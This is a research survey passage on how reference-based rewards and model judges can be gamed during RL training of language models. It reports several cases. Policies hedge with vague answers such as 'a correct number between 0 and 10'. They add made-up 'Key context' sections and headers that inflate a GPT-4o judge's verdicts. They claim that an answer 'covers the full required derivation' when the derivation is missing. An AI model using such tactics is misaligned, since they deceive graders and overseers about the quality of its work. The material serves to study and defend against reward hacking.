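Model judges accept some hedged answers. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on models that take both images and text, describes pilot runs with a carelessly designed checker. After more than 500 training iterations, the policy answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the model judges gave these answers high rewards.

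Both responses may well be true, which could be why the judges accepted them, but neither gives the value that the question asks for. The first also includes a statement that it is correct, as do some of the deceptive responses in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The GLM developers do not report how often the policy gave such answers, which judges accepted them or what the grading prompt said. The case shows that training can produce this kind of hedge, but not how likely that is.

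The developers made several changes to their reward system:

- The policy has to enclose its final answer in special markers, and the checker compares only the enclosed text with the reference. The examples used to prepare the policy for reinforcement learning allow only one such span.
- Each subject has its own checker. In maths, for instance, a program compares numerical answers within a tolerance.
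- The developers recommend testing each checker on the kinds of output that the policy produces in that subject, and revising it according to the results.

The developers introduced the markers mainly because models were unreliable at extracting the final answer from a long response. The markers also stop the policy from scattering candidates through its response, but it can still put a vague phrase between them. A purely numerical comparison would reject a phrase such as "a correct number between 0 and 10". But a model judge still grades answers to general image questions that fail the exact match, as well as physics answers with units. The developers do not compare the policy's behaviour before and after the changes, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

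Even isolated faults in a checker are well worth fixing, because they can affect performance on other tasks. In one run that mixed many kinds of task, the policy exploited a weak checker for questions about several images. Scores on science and maths benchmarks then fell sharply too, although the checker for those subjects was well designed.

### A test with prompted hedges

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether hedging fools judges without training a policy. They used questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, as free-response questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B wrote a plain answer of three or four sentences to each question, and then three manipulated ones:

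- For the "strategic" answer, the prompt told the model to stay vague and to consider including several answers if it was unsure.
- For the "forward" answer, the model saw the options. It had to put the most correct one near the beginning and the most incorrect one near the end, and present both as equally valid.
- For the "verbose" answer, the model wrote 10 to 15 sentences.

Four small models (GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B) graded all the answers against the reference. Each judge graded them once with a binary prompt, which allows only 0 or 1, and once with a continuous prompt, which allows scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both prompts describe the judge as a strict grader that compares content with the reference.

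Plain answers scored higher than manipulated ones in almost every comparison, contrary to what Khatore and colleagues expected. They conclude that answer matching is generally robust to low-effort manipulation. Their judges only had to check whether a response agreed with a known answer, and a vague or contradictory response usually does not. Extra length did not raise scores either. The main exception was Gemma-2-2B with the binary prompt, which gave far higher scores than the other judges and sometimes accepted every answer in a set.

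The next table shows how often a strategic answer succeeded on GPQA Diamond. With the binary prompt, it succeeded if the judge accepted it and rejected the plain answer, and with the continuous prompt, if it scored higher than the plain answer. The ranges cover both answering models and both types of question, quantitative and qualitative.

| Judge | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1–3.8% | 32.6–48.9% |
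| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8–6.5% | 20.7–34.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8–9.4% | 17.4–47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0–7.6% | 13.0–28.3% |

Khatore and colleagues take this as evidence that binary scoring is more robust, since a judge using a continuous scale can give some credit to a partly matching answer. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as a success on the continuous scale, while a binary success requires the verdict to change.

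The average scores are more informative. With continuous scoring on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 mini's strategic answers did worse than its plain ones in all eight comparisons, while Qwen2.5-7B's did slightly better in seven of eight. With binary scoring, Qwen2.5-7B's strategic answers did better in only three of eight, and two of those involved Gemma-2-2B. Qwen2.5-7B is probably the weaker of the two answering models, so its gains fit the prediction that hedging helps most when the best candidate is unlikely to be right. The difference between the two scoring methods also suggests that continuous scoring makes hedging more attractive by giving credit to vague answers.

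These results are consistent with the GLM case. Khatore and colleagues used the same few prompts for every question and did not adapt them to the judge, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Training does adapt the policy to the judge, so it can settle on one wording that scores higher than a plain answer even if most hedges score lower. The GLM policy had over 500 iterations to find such a wording. Khatore and colleagues' result is better evidence about the start of a run, when a strict binary judge will probably reward the policy's usual hedges less than its plain answers and so discourage them.

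The test also leaves the acceptance rate a_k unknown. The strategic prompt told the models that they did not need to be accurate, so many of the responses may not have contained the right answer, and a judge would have been correct to reject those.

A developer can measure a_k directly by taking wrong answers from the policy, adding the reference as a second or third candidate, and counting how often the judge accepts the result. Sampling the same question many times gives a rough estimate of the probabilities, since the share of correct samples approximates the chance that a committed answer is right. With both estimates, the developer can identify the questions where hedging would have a higher expected reward than committing to one answer.

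### Making the policy commit

The simplest remedy is a single field for the final answer, as in the GLM system. A developer can also let the judge select the answer. Under the grading prompt in *OpenResearcher* (2026), a project that generates training data for research agents, the judge must extract one exact final answer, or write "None" if the response has none. The judge must mark the answer wrong if there is any ambiguity or inconsistency.

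A required field causes some false negatives, because the policy may solve the problem but leave the field empty or omit part of a multi-part answer. Having the judge extract the answer avoids the format requirement but adds a step where the judge can make mistakes. Neither method prevents the policy from writing "pneumonia or tuberculosis" as its final answer, so the judge also needs a rule for that case.

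Benchmarks of factual questions have developed rules for answers that cover several candidates. SimpleQA's judge grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under the original prompt, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, a response is incorrect if it suggests three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, even though one pair is right. If the reference is 120,000, "more than 50,000" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

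*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, changed the rule for lists so that a response may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, which the judge then grades. A response that never commits counts as not attempted. The developers wanted to ensure that listing guesses never improves a model's score.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, it makes no difference whether the grader marks a list of candidate answers as incorrect or not attempted. It does matter if the developer discourages guessing by giving "I don't know" a higher reward than a wrong answer, because a list marked as not attempted would then earn the same reward as "I don't know".

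Judges may also apply these rules inconsistently. *SimpleQA Verified* graded each response ten times with the original judge and examined the responses whose verdicts varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were one of four recurring patterns among them. A judge also has to distinguish a list of alternatives from a list of required parts, because a strict rule against several answers will cause false negatives on questions that ask for more than one thing.

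*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes FactForm, a grader in which the judge fills in a short form whose first field records whether the response commits to an answer. A program then turns the form into a score, and a response with several candidates gets a base score of 0.25. FactForm also checks facts against retrieved evidence and costs about $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for an ordinary judge with a reference. It was designed for evaluation. If it were used as a training reward, the policy would score higher on average by listing several candidates than by committing to one whenever its best candidate had less than about a 25% chance of being right.

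The evidence for these rules comes from evaluation, not training. No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy against the same model judge with and without a rule against giving several answers. Such a rule should lower a_k and, by the condition for hedging, reduce hedging. How far a_k falls under training pressure is unknown.

### Rewarding sets of answers

When a question has several correct answers, a rule against lists punishes the best response. Zhang and colleagues instead reward the policy for finding all the correct answers without adding wrong ones. Precision here is the share of the listed answers that match a reference, and recall is the share of the references that the list includes. The main part of the reward is their harmonic mean, F1:

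F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there is only one reference, F1 gives the right answer alone a score of 1, a list of two that contains it 0.67, and a list of three 0.5. With the earlier probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected scores are 0.40 for one candidate, 0.47 for two and 0.45 for three. So F1 reduces the incentive to hedge but does not remove it. Adding a second candidate raises the expected score whenever that candidate is more than half as likely to be right as the first. *ZeroSearch* uses F1 over words to counter overlong answers, and the same arithmetic applies if each candidate is one word.

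*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of answers per response, so a policy can't gain by listing more. In its method, multi-answer reinforcement learning, the policy must give exactly K answers, each in its own field, and earns a point for each correct one. If any two answers are the same, the whole response earns nothing.

In a second version, the policy also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the reward falls by the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. This penalty is smallest on average when the confidence equals the true probability that the answer is correct. For an answer that is right 40% of the time, a confidence of 0.4 gives an average squared error of 0.24, and a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.49. If the question has only one correct answer, the policy also loses a separate reward for correct formatting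 when its confidences add up to more than 1.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks, using this second version with K = 3. They compared it with the same model trained to give one answer and a confidence, and sampled three separate times. The diagnosis task accepts several diseases for each patient. Each trivia question has one correct answer, but they removed some of the information needed to find it. In the coding task, different programs can solve the same problem.

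| Task | Correct answers per set, single-answer training | Correct answers per set, multi-answer training | First answer correct, single | First answer correct, multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% |
| Trivia | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% |
| Coding | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% |

Multi-answer training found more correct answers on every task and used less than half as many tokens per set of answers. On the diagnosis task, however, the accuracy of the policy's first answer was 12 points lower. This tradeoff would hurt a developer who needs one reliable answer, but it might help a doctor listing diseases to test for.

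The stated confidences were not always reliable. On the trivia task, the confidences in each set tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer. Training did not correct this, despite the penalty.

For the diagnoses, Puri and colleagues compared each field with the references by exact string match. Free-text answers would need a model judge to grade each field separately, so a set of three would take three grading decisions instead of one. The judge would still need to reject vague answers, because an answer like "a lung infection" covers several diagnoses in a single field.

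## Imitating the form of the reference

In the usual training loop, the policy never sees the reference answer. It can still learn to write like the references, because those in one dataset tend to have similar length, layout, vocabulary and tone, often because a single model wrote them all. If answers that resemble the reference get higher rewards, these shared traits raise the reward on every question, whereas the facts in a reference help with only one. Style can therefore be easier to learn than content. Similarly, in Li, Pandey and Chen's toy experiment, wrong answers spread more easily when many questions shared them.

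Suppose a question asks why ice floats, and the reference answer is "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." The correct answer "Freezing makes water expand, so the solid is lighter for its size" shares only 2 of its 12 words with the reference, while the wrong answer "Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water" shares 9 of its 10. A reward based on shared words therefore gives the wrong answer a higher score. If most references restate the question and continue with "because", the policy can raise its reward by learning that pattern, even if it learns no physics.

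### How much credit rewards give for form

Rewards that use a reference differ in how much they depend on its wording and layout. The table lists them roughly from most to least dependent.

| Reward | What it measures | Correct answers that earn too little |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU) | Word sequences shared with the reference | Almost any rewording, and much shorter answers |
| Learned similarity (PrefBERT) | A small model's rating of the answer against the reference | Answers in a style that the ratings behind the model disfavour |
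| Key content and style checks (RLVRR) | The reference's keywords in order, plus its length and formatting | Synonyms, points in another order, other layouts |
| Probability of the reference (VeriFree, RLPR) | How likely the policy is to write the reference after its reasoning | Sound reasoning that leads to the same answer in other words |
| Judge asked about meaning | Whether the answer and the reference agree | Rewordings that the judge fails to recognise |

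BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the answer's word sequences also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that appear in the reference, for n from 1 to 4, and wₙ is a weight, usually ¼. BP penalises short answers. It is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. The wrong answer about ice scores 0.66. The correct one scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

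BLEU nevertheless worked well for general instruction following. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) used it as the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 general instructions, mostly writing tasks. The policy's average on four instruction-following benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training with a reward model. On such tasks, an answer with the right facts and the requested format tends to share more words with a good reference. BLEU did poorly on maths and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look very different.

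PrefBERT replaces word counts with a learned score. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained this 150-million-parameter model on 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5. It reads the reference and the answer, but not the question, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then rated answers from several models without knowing which model wrote each one. They gave at least 4 out of 5 to 51.0% of answers from the model trained with PrefBERT, compared with 37.8% for the original model and 41.7% for a model trained with ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap.

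The training also changed how the policy wrote:

| Training | Answers with Markdown formatting | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 21.9% | 182 |
| PrefBERT reward | 81.3% | 258 |
| Reward model without a reference | 66.8% | 710 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 16.0% | 146 |

The references probably contained little Markdown, since the model fine-tuned to copy them used it least. Training with ROUGE-L moved the policy slightly towards the references' style, as expected. Training with PrefBERT moved it sharply in the opposite direction, so the policy must have learned to use Markdown from the preferences built into the score. A learned similarity score can therefore teach a style that the references do not have. The fine-tuned model's answers were often vague or shallow because it copied weak references, many of them from a Reddit forum.

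RLVRR scores content and style separately. In this method, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, a language model lists the key points of each reference and picks out keywords for each point. A program then lists these keywords in the order in which they occur in the reference and in the policy's answer. The score for a key point is

length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer list

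The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has keywords A, B, C, an answer with A, C, B scores 2/3, and one with A, A, B, B, C, C scores 3/6. The content reward is the average over key points. The style reward comes from short programs that a language model writes for each reference to check traits such as length and Markdown. The final reward is the average of the two.

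The formula needs to account for order and repetition. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, the policy wrote very long answers to include more of them, and its average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. But RLVRR gives no credit for synonyms. If the keywords are "less dense" and "liquid water", the correct answer about ice scores 0 for content and the wrong one scores 0.5.

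### Using the policy's own probabilities

VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, does without a judge. The policy reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. Software then puts the reference answer y* where the policy's own answer would go, and the reward is the probability that the policy would have written it:

R = π(y* | x, z)

If y* is the only correct answer, this equals the average reward from exact matching. An exact-match checker gives 1 when the policy writes y* and 0 when it writes anything else, so the average over all possible answers y is

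Σ π(y | x, z) × 1{y = y*} = π(y* | x, z)

where 1{y = y*} is 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. VeriFree computes this average directly, so the reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to sample. This makes the training signal less noisy.

Because of this equivalence, VeriFree also shares the weakness of exact matching, which is a poor reward when several wordings are correct. Suppose the reference is "8/5", and after some reasoning the policy would write "8/5" with probability 0.4 and "1.6" with probability 0.5. A perfect judge would give an average reward of 0.9, but VeriFree gives 0.4. The policy can raise its reward to 0.9 by always writing the fraction, with no improvement in its reasoning. VeriFree encourages this further because each update also trains the policy on the reference text, weighted by the reward, so the policy does see the references.

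Longer references make the problem worse, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and one unexpected word can bring it close to zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead:

r = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

If the three tokens of a reference have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.006 and their mean is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but barely changes the mean. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with a product-based reward, their policy's score on TheoremQA, a science benchmark, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

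Averaging reduces the penalty for a synonym but does not remove it. If the first token had a probability of 0.9, the mean would be 0.83, so the reward is about a third lower when a different first word is more likely. In the ice example, reasoning that mentions density makes the words "less dense" more likely than equally sound reasoning about volume and weight does. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference would get without reasoning, to remove credit for wording that is easy to predict. But it subtracts the same amount from every answer to a question, so the reasoning about volume and weight still gets a lower reward.

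Both methods did well compared with using a trained judge. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with General-Verifier as the judge raised it to 65.9%. Across seven benchmarks, Yu and colleagues report an average of 53.6% for RLPR, 52.0% for the model that Ma and colleagues trained with General-Verifier, and 49.4% for VeriFree. But General-Verifier is a weak baseline, because it accepts many responses with no content. MMLU-Pro is also multiple-choice, so it would not show whether a policy had learned to favor the references' wording.

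Jiang and colleagues compared several of these rewards on the same 10,000 open-ended instructions. The table gives the average over five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model without a reference | 28.8 | 37.3 |
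| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

BLEU did worse than fine-tuning here, but better in Chang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They chose the instructions on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores, which may explain part of the difference. RLVRR came first, although half of its reward is for style. Some of its lead may reflect bias in the grading, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the references and the closely related GPT-4.1-mini graded at least one of the benchmarks.

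### When style is part of the task

Rewarding resemblance makes sense if the developer wants the policy to write like the references. A hospital that trains a model to write to patients may care about tone and length as well as medical accuracy, and a good letter used as a reference shows all three. Many instructions also ask for a particular form. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the prompt asks for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The response that labeled each language and gave the correct figure of 6.1 billion had a BLEU score of 0.18, while one with wrong figures had 0.10. Li and colleagues found that the policy they trained with PrefBERT was better than the untrained model at following instructions such as "explain in 2 sentences".

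In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, removing the style checks lowered the 3B policy's average from 31.1 to 28.3. Removing the content reward lowered it to 18.1, so the style checks helped but could not replace the content reward.

This only works if the references are worth imitating. When Chang and colleagues used BLEU to predict which of two responses people preferred, references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement. References from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, less than the 65.1% from always choosing the longer response. The length of the references also mattered, as those from Gemini-2.5-Pro were about 4.5 times as long as the responses and gave only 69.5% agreement.

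Rewarding the reference's style also makes sense only if the developer wants that style on every prompt, because the policy will probably apply it everywhere. BLEU combines style and content in one number, but RLVRR scores style separately, which at least lets the developer decide how much it should count.

### Judges that reward layout and claims

One of Shi and colleagues' prompts asked the judge for similarity, but form can influence the verdict even when the prompt asks about meaning and form should earn no credit. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The judge, GPT-4o, saw the reference answer and used the grading prompt from SimpleQA. After about 400 steps, the share of answers it marked correct rose from roughly 30% to 95%. On SimpleQA questions, which were not in the training data, the share rose from 5%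 to 95%.

The policy had not become more accurate. In a separate evaluation on 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. The post does not explain why this acceptance rate is so far below the 95% in the training curves. On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's responses had headers and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section. The same judge gave nearly identical verdicts when Su repeated the grading five times, so the errors were systematic.

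HotpotQA's reference answers are short, so the policy cannot have copied this layout from them. It learned a form that the grader favoured, as happened with PrefBERT and Markdown. These responses looked like careful answers, unlike an empty opener such as "Thought process:".

To test whether layout caused the errors, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers and bullet points to existing responses without changing their answers, then graded them again. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. The exploiting policy's score rose from 31.3% to 41.3% on SimpleQA but fell from 50.7% to 46.7% on HotpotQA. This is good evidence that layout matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4o knows more facts than a 4-billion-parameter model and may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. Su does not report how many of the reformatted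 responses contained the reference answer.

Only one of the 16 runs in the project went wrong. Su then replaced the long SimpleQA prompt with a five-line one that asks whether the two answers are semantically equivalent, and saw no further exploitation in many later runs. It is hard to know whether the new prompt was the reason without repeating the original run under both prompts.

Policies can also learn to describe a good answer instead of giving one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, saw this with a judge that had a rubric but no reference answer. They first fine-tuned a policy on a larger model's responses to science questions. The larger model was given the rubric and told to maximise its score. They then trained the policy with the judge's scores as the reward, and its responses increasingly included claims that they met the criteria. When asked to derive a formula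 in statistical physics, the policy wrote that its answer "covers the full required derivation" and that it was at least 7,000 words long. The judge gave this response full marks, although the derivation was missing.

After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of responses. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to ignore claims of correctness and quote supporting text for each content criterion. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could therefore detect the missing content when instructed to look for it.

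The larger model's responses may have contained such claims alongside real content. If so, fine-tuning would have taught the policy to make them, and the judge would have reinforced them. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy that started from on-policy distillation, in which the policy writes its own responses and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. After reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of its responses were flagged, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889.

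Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not solve the problem. The fine-tuned policy then learned to write outlines, with lines such as "Provide a quantitative example" in place of an actual example. Regrading lowered its score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### Right answers from unsound work

A judge that compares only final answers also rewards unsound work that happens to reach the right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained with rewards for final answers only. They found six ways in which unsound work led to a correct answer.

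| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the triangle is equilateral | 18 |
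| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

Memory probably explains many of the miracle steps. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults.

Mang and colleagues then trained a policy with a reward model that scores the whole solution against a rubric for the problem. They measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the rate was 26.7% after training on final answers and 62.6% after training with the rubric. Miracle steps became 71% less common.

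Newer and larger models also take invalid shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) evaluated 11 models on difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. Some correct answers came from guessing, searching or similar shortcuts instead of the step the problem was meant to test. GPT-4.1 had the highest share of these, at 44.1% of its correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. Among all solutions, correct or not, the share with such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest set. The panel of models used to detect shortcuts found only 61% of those that human experts had identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

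Ren and colleagues do not count a method as a shortcut merely because it differs from the reference solution, but shortcuts are hard to distinguish from valid alternative methods. In one of their examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given product. The model took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found the primes. They count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. Yet a number has only one prime factorisation, so finding the six primes proves that the answer is right. A reward that penalised this solution would penalise valid work. A judge that compared each derivation with the reference's would do the same, so grading the reasoning can again favour responses that imitate the reference's form.

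### Separating form from content

A developer can test a reward before training by paraphrasing or reformatting answers of known correctness without changing their content. If the reward depends only on content, the scores should stay the same. Someone has to check that the rewrites kept the content unchanged, especially if a stronger model wrote them. The most useful comparison is between correct answers in an unfamiliar style and wrong answers in the references' style, like the two about ice. If the wrong answers score higher, training is likely to reinforce the style.

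Another test kept the answer fixed and varied the reference. With five references from different models, BLEU agreed with human preferences 74.2% of the time, slightly more often than with the best single reference. An answer with unusual wording is more likely to match at least one of several references.

Of these ideas, only the use of several references has been tested in a controlled experiment during training, and the gains were small. Jiang and colleagues' 3B policy averaged 31.1 with three references per instruction and 30.7 with one. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent correct answers to a set of maths problems, which improved VeriFree's results slightly. Neither experiment varied style much, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the references in the first and the answers in the second were short mathematical expressions.

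No published training run appears to have paraphrased or reformatted the policy's answers before grading them. The easiest way to do this would be to use a program that strips headers, bullets and bold text from each answer before the judge reads it. This would not remove made-up context or claims of completeness. Wang and colleagues require the judge to quote supporting text, which addresses those claims more directly, but they used this requirement only to grade finished responses, so no policy has yet been trained against it.

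## When the reference answer is wrong or incomplete

A judge that compares every answer with the reference perfectly can still give wrong rewards if the reference is wrong or incomplete. The table shows four ways this can happen.

| Fault | Question | Reference answer | Correct answer that earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reference | What is 17 × 6? | 112 | 102 |
| One of several correct answers | Name a prime number between 20 and 30 | 23 | 29 |
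| Outdated answer | What is the world's population, to the nearest billion? | 7 billion | 8 billion |
| Ambiguous question | What is the capital of Georgia? | Atlanta | Tbilisi |

A reference answer can be false, outdated, only one of several correct answers, or correct for only one reading of an ambiguous question. All four faults cause false negatives, where the grader rejects correct answers. A false or outdated reference also causes false positives, since any answer that matches it is wrong. In the other two cases, a matching answer is still correct, so training on the reference narrows the policy's answers but doesn't teach it anything false.

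### How common the faults are

The highest error rate comes from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a sample of 600 training items and had to correct 372 of them (62%). One person corrected each faulty item and a second checked the correction. Errors are common in this kind of data because everyday language is ambiguous and the right query depends on what the database contains.

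References written with the help of a model can also be unreliable. MedCalc-Bench asks for medical risk scores computed from a patient's notes. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the clinical facts and scripts to calculate the scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the 1,047 test references are wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of coding problems.

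In two audits, many of the faults came from outdated answers and ambiguous questions. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates research questions from a database of facts, and annotators found 76% of 354 questions valid. Stale or incorrect data caused 35% of the errors, mostly in company filings, where the figures change every quarter. Ambiguous descriptions caused another 28%. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) analyses 17 biology questions that experts had revised and counts 24 faults, 21 of them in the instructions. One question asked for a correlation without specifying whether to use expression levels, fold changes or P-values, so correcting the stored answer would not fix it.

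Wrong references also make questions look harder than they are. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports that some questions in a maths training set looked trivial but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of these had wrong references. A developer who selects difficult questions for training may therefore be selecting faulty ones.

### Wrong references that the policy reproduces

A wrong reference does the most damage if the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference active if the policy has some chance of producing it and inactive otherwise.

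Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and in eight attempts the policy outputs 12 five times, 15 twice and 10 once. The table shows the advantage of each answer under three references.

| Reference | Each answer of 12 | Each answer of 15 | The answer of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15 (wrong, active) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 51 (wrong, inactive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

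If the reference is 51, no answer earns a reward and the prompt is wasted. If the reference is 15, training makes a wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely, even though most of the policy's answers were correct.

Under this definition, a wrong reference still counts as active even if the policy almost never produces its answer. If the policy gives that answer 1% of the time, a group of eight contains it only about 8% of the time, and the other groups provide no signal. At 25%, about 90% of groups contain it.

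Reinforcement learning is less sensitive to wrong references than fine-tuning because it reinforces an error in the reference only when the policy produces that error itself. Fine-tuning trains the model to output every reference, even those it would not have produced itself. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) makes this argument for speech recognition, where a second model writes the reference transcripts. Two models tend to make different mistakes, so the policy rarely repeats the second model's errors exactly. When it does, training reinforces them, so the paper calls the process "self-limiting rather than self-correcting".

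A model judge probably makes more wrong references active than a rule checker does, because it rewards the same false claim in any wording.

Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of wrong reference by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. They created inactive errors by replacing references with strings the policy was unlikely to write, and active errors by using wrong answers the policy had just produced. The table shows the average score on six maths benchmarks, where the untrained policy scored 24.8. The "repaired" columns show the same runs with a correction method that the next part explains.

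| Wrong references | Inactive | Inactive, repaired | Active | Active, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

At error rates of 30% to 70%, active errors lowered scores on these benchmarks by only one or two points more than inactive ones did. The gap was larger on three tests outside maths, where the average score at 70% was 46.7 with active errors and 54.7 with inactive ones. At 90%, active errors left the policy worse than before training. Active errors are a harsh test because each wrong reference matched an answer the policy had just given, whereas a fixed wrong reference in a real dataset often would not.

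Inactive errors lower scores more than would be expected if they only wasted prompts. With 4,000 problems and 50% inactive errors, the policy had about 2,000 usable problems but scored 40.5, compared with 44.5 when it had 720 usable problems out of 800. A shortage of problems cannot explain the lower score, but the wasted groups may have left fewer useful answers in each update.

### Replacing a reference with the majority answer

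Yang and colleagues noticed that, early in training, the policy improved almost as quickly on problems with wrong references as on problems with correct ones. Learning from the correct references helps it solve the other problems too, so its most common answer may be right even when the reference is wrong. Their method, Online Label Refinement, replaces suspect references with that answer during training.

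In each pass through the data, the method records the policy's most common answer to each problem and the share of the group that gave it. After the first few passes, it replaces the reference if two conditions hold:

- The share has been rising. The method fits a straight line to the recorded shares, and the slope has to exceed a threshold, for which 0.05 per pass worked best in most settings.
- The answer is stable, meaning that the current majority answer is also the one that has been the majority most often so far.

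If 12 was the most common answer in five passes, with shares of 3/8, 4/8, 5/8, 5/8 and 6/8, the slope of those shares is 0.0875 and 12 replaces the reference answer.

In the run with 50% active errors, over 90% of the majority answers that met both conditions were correct, compared with less than 70% of the rest. Dropping either condition lowered selection accuracy by about 20 points. Training on majority answers from the start, ignoring the references altogether, gave an average of 36.9, compared with 41.9 for the repaired run with active errors and 44.9 for the one with inactive errors.

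The method's theoretical justification depends on three assumptions. The correct answer must start out more probable than the wrong reference. Learning from one problem must help with others. And the share of wrong references must stay below a threshold:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

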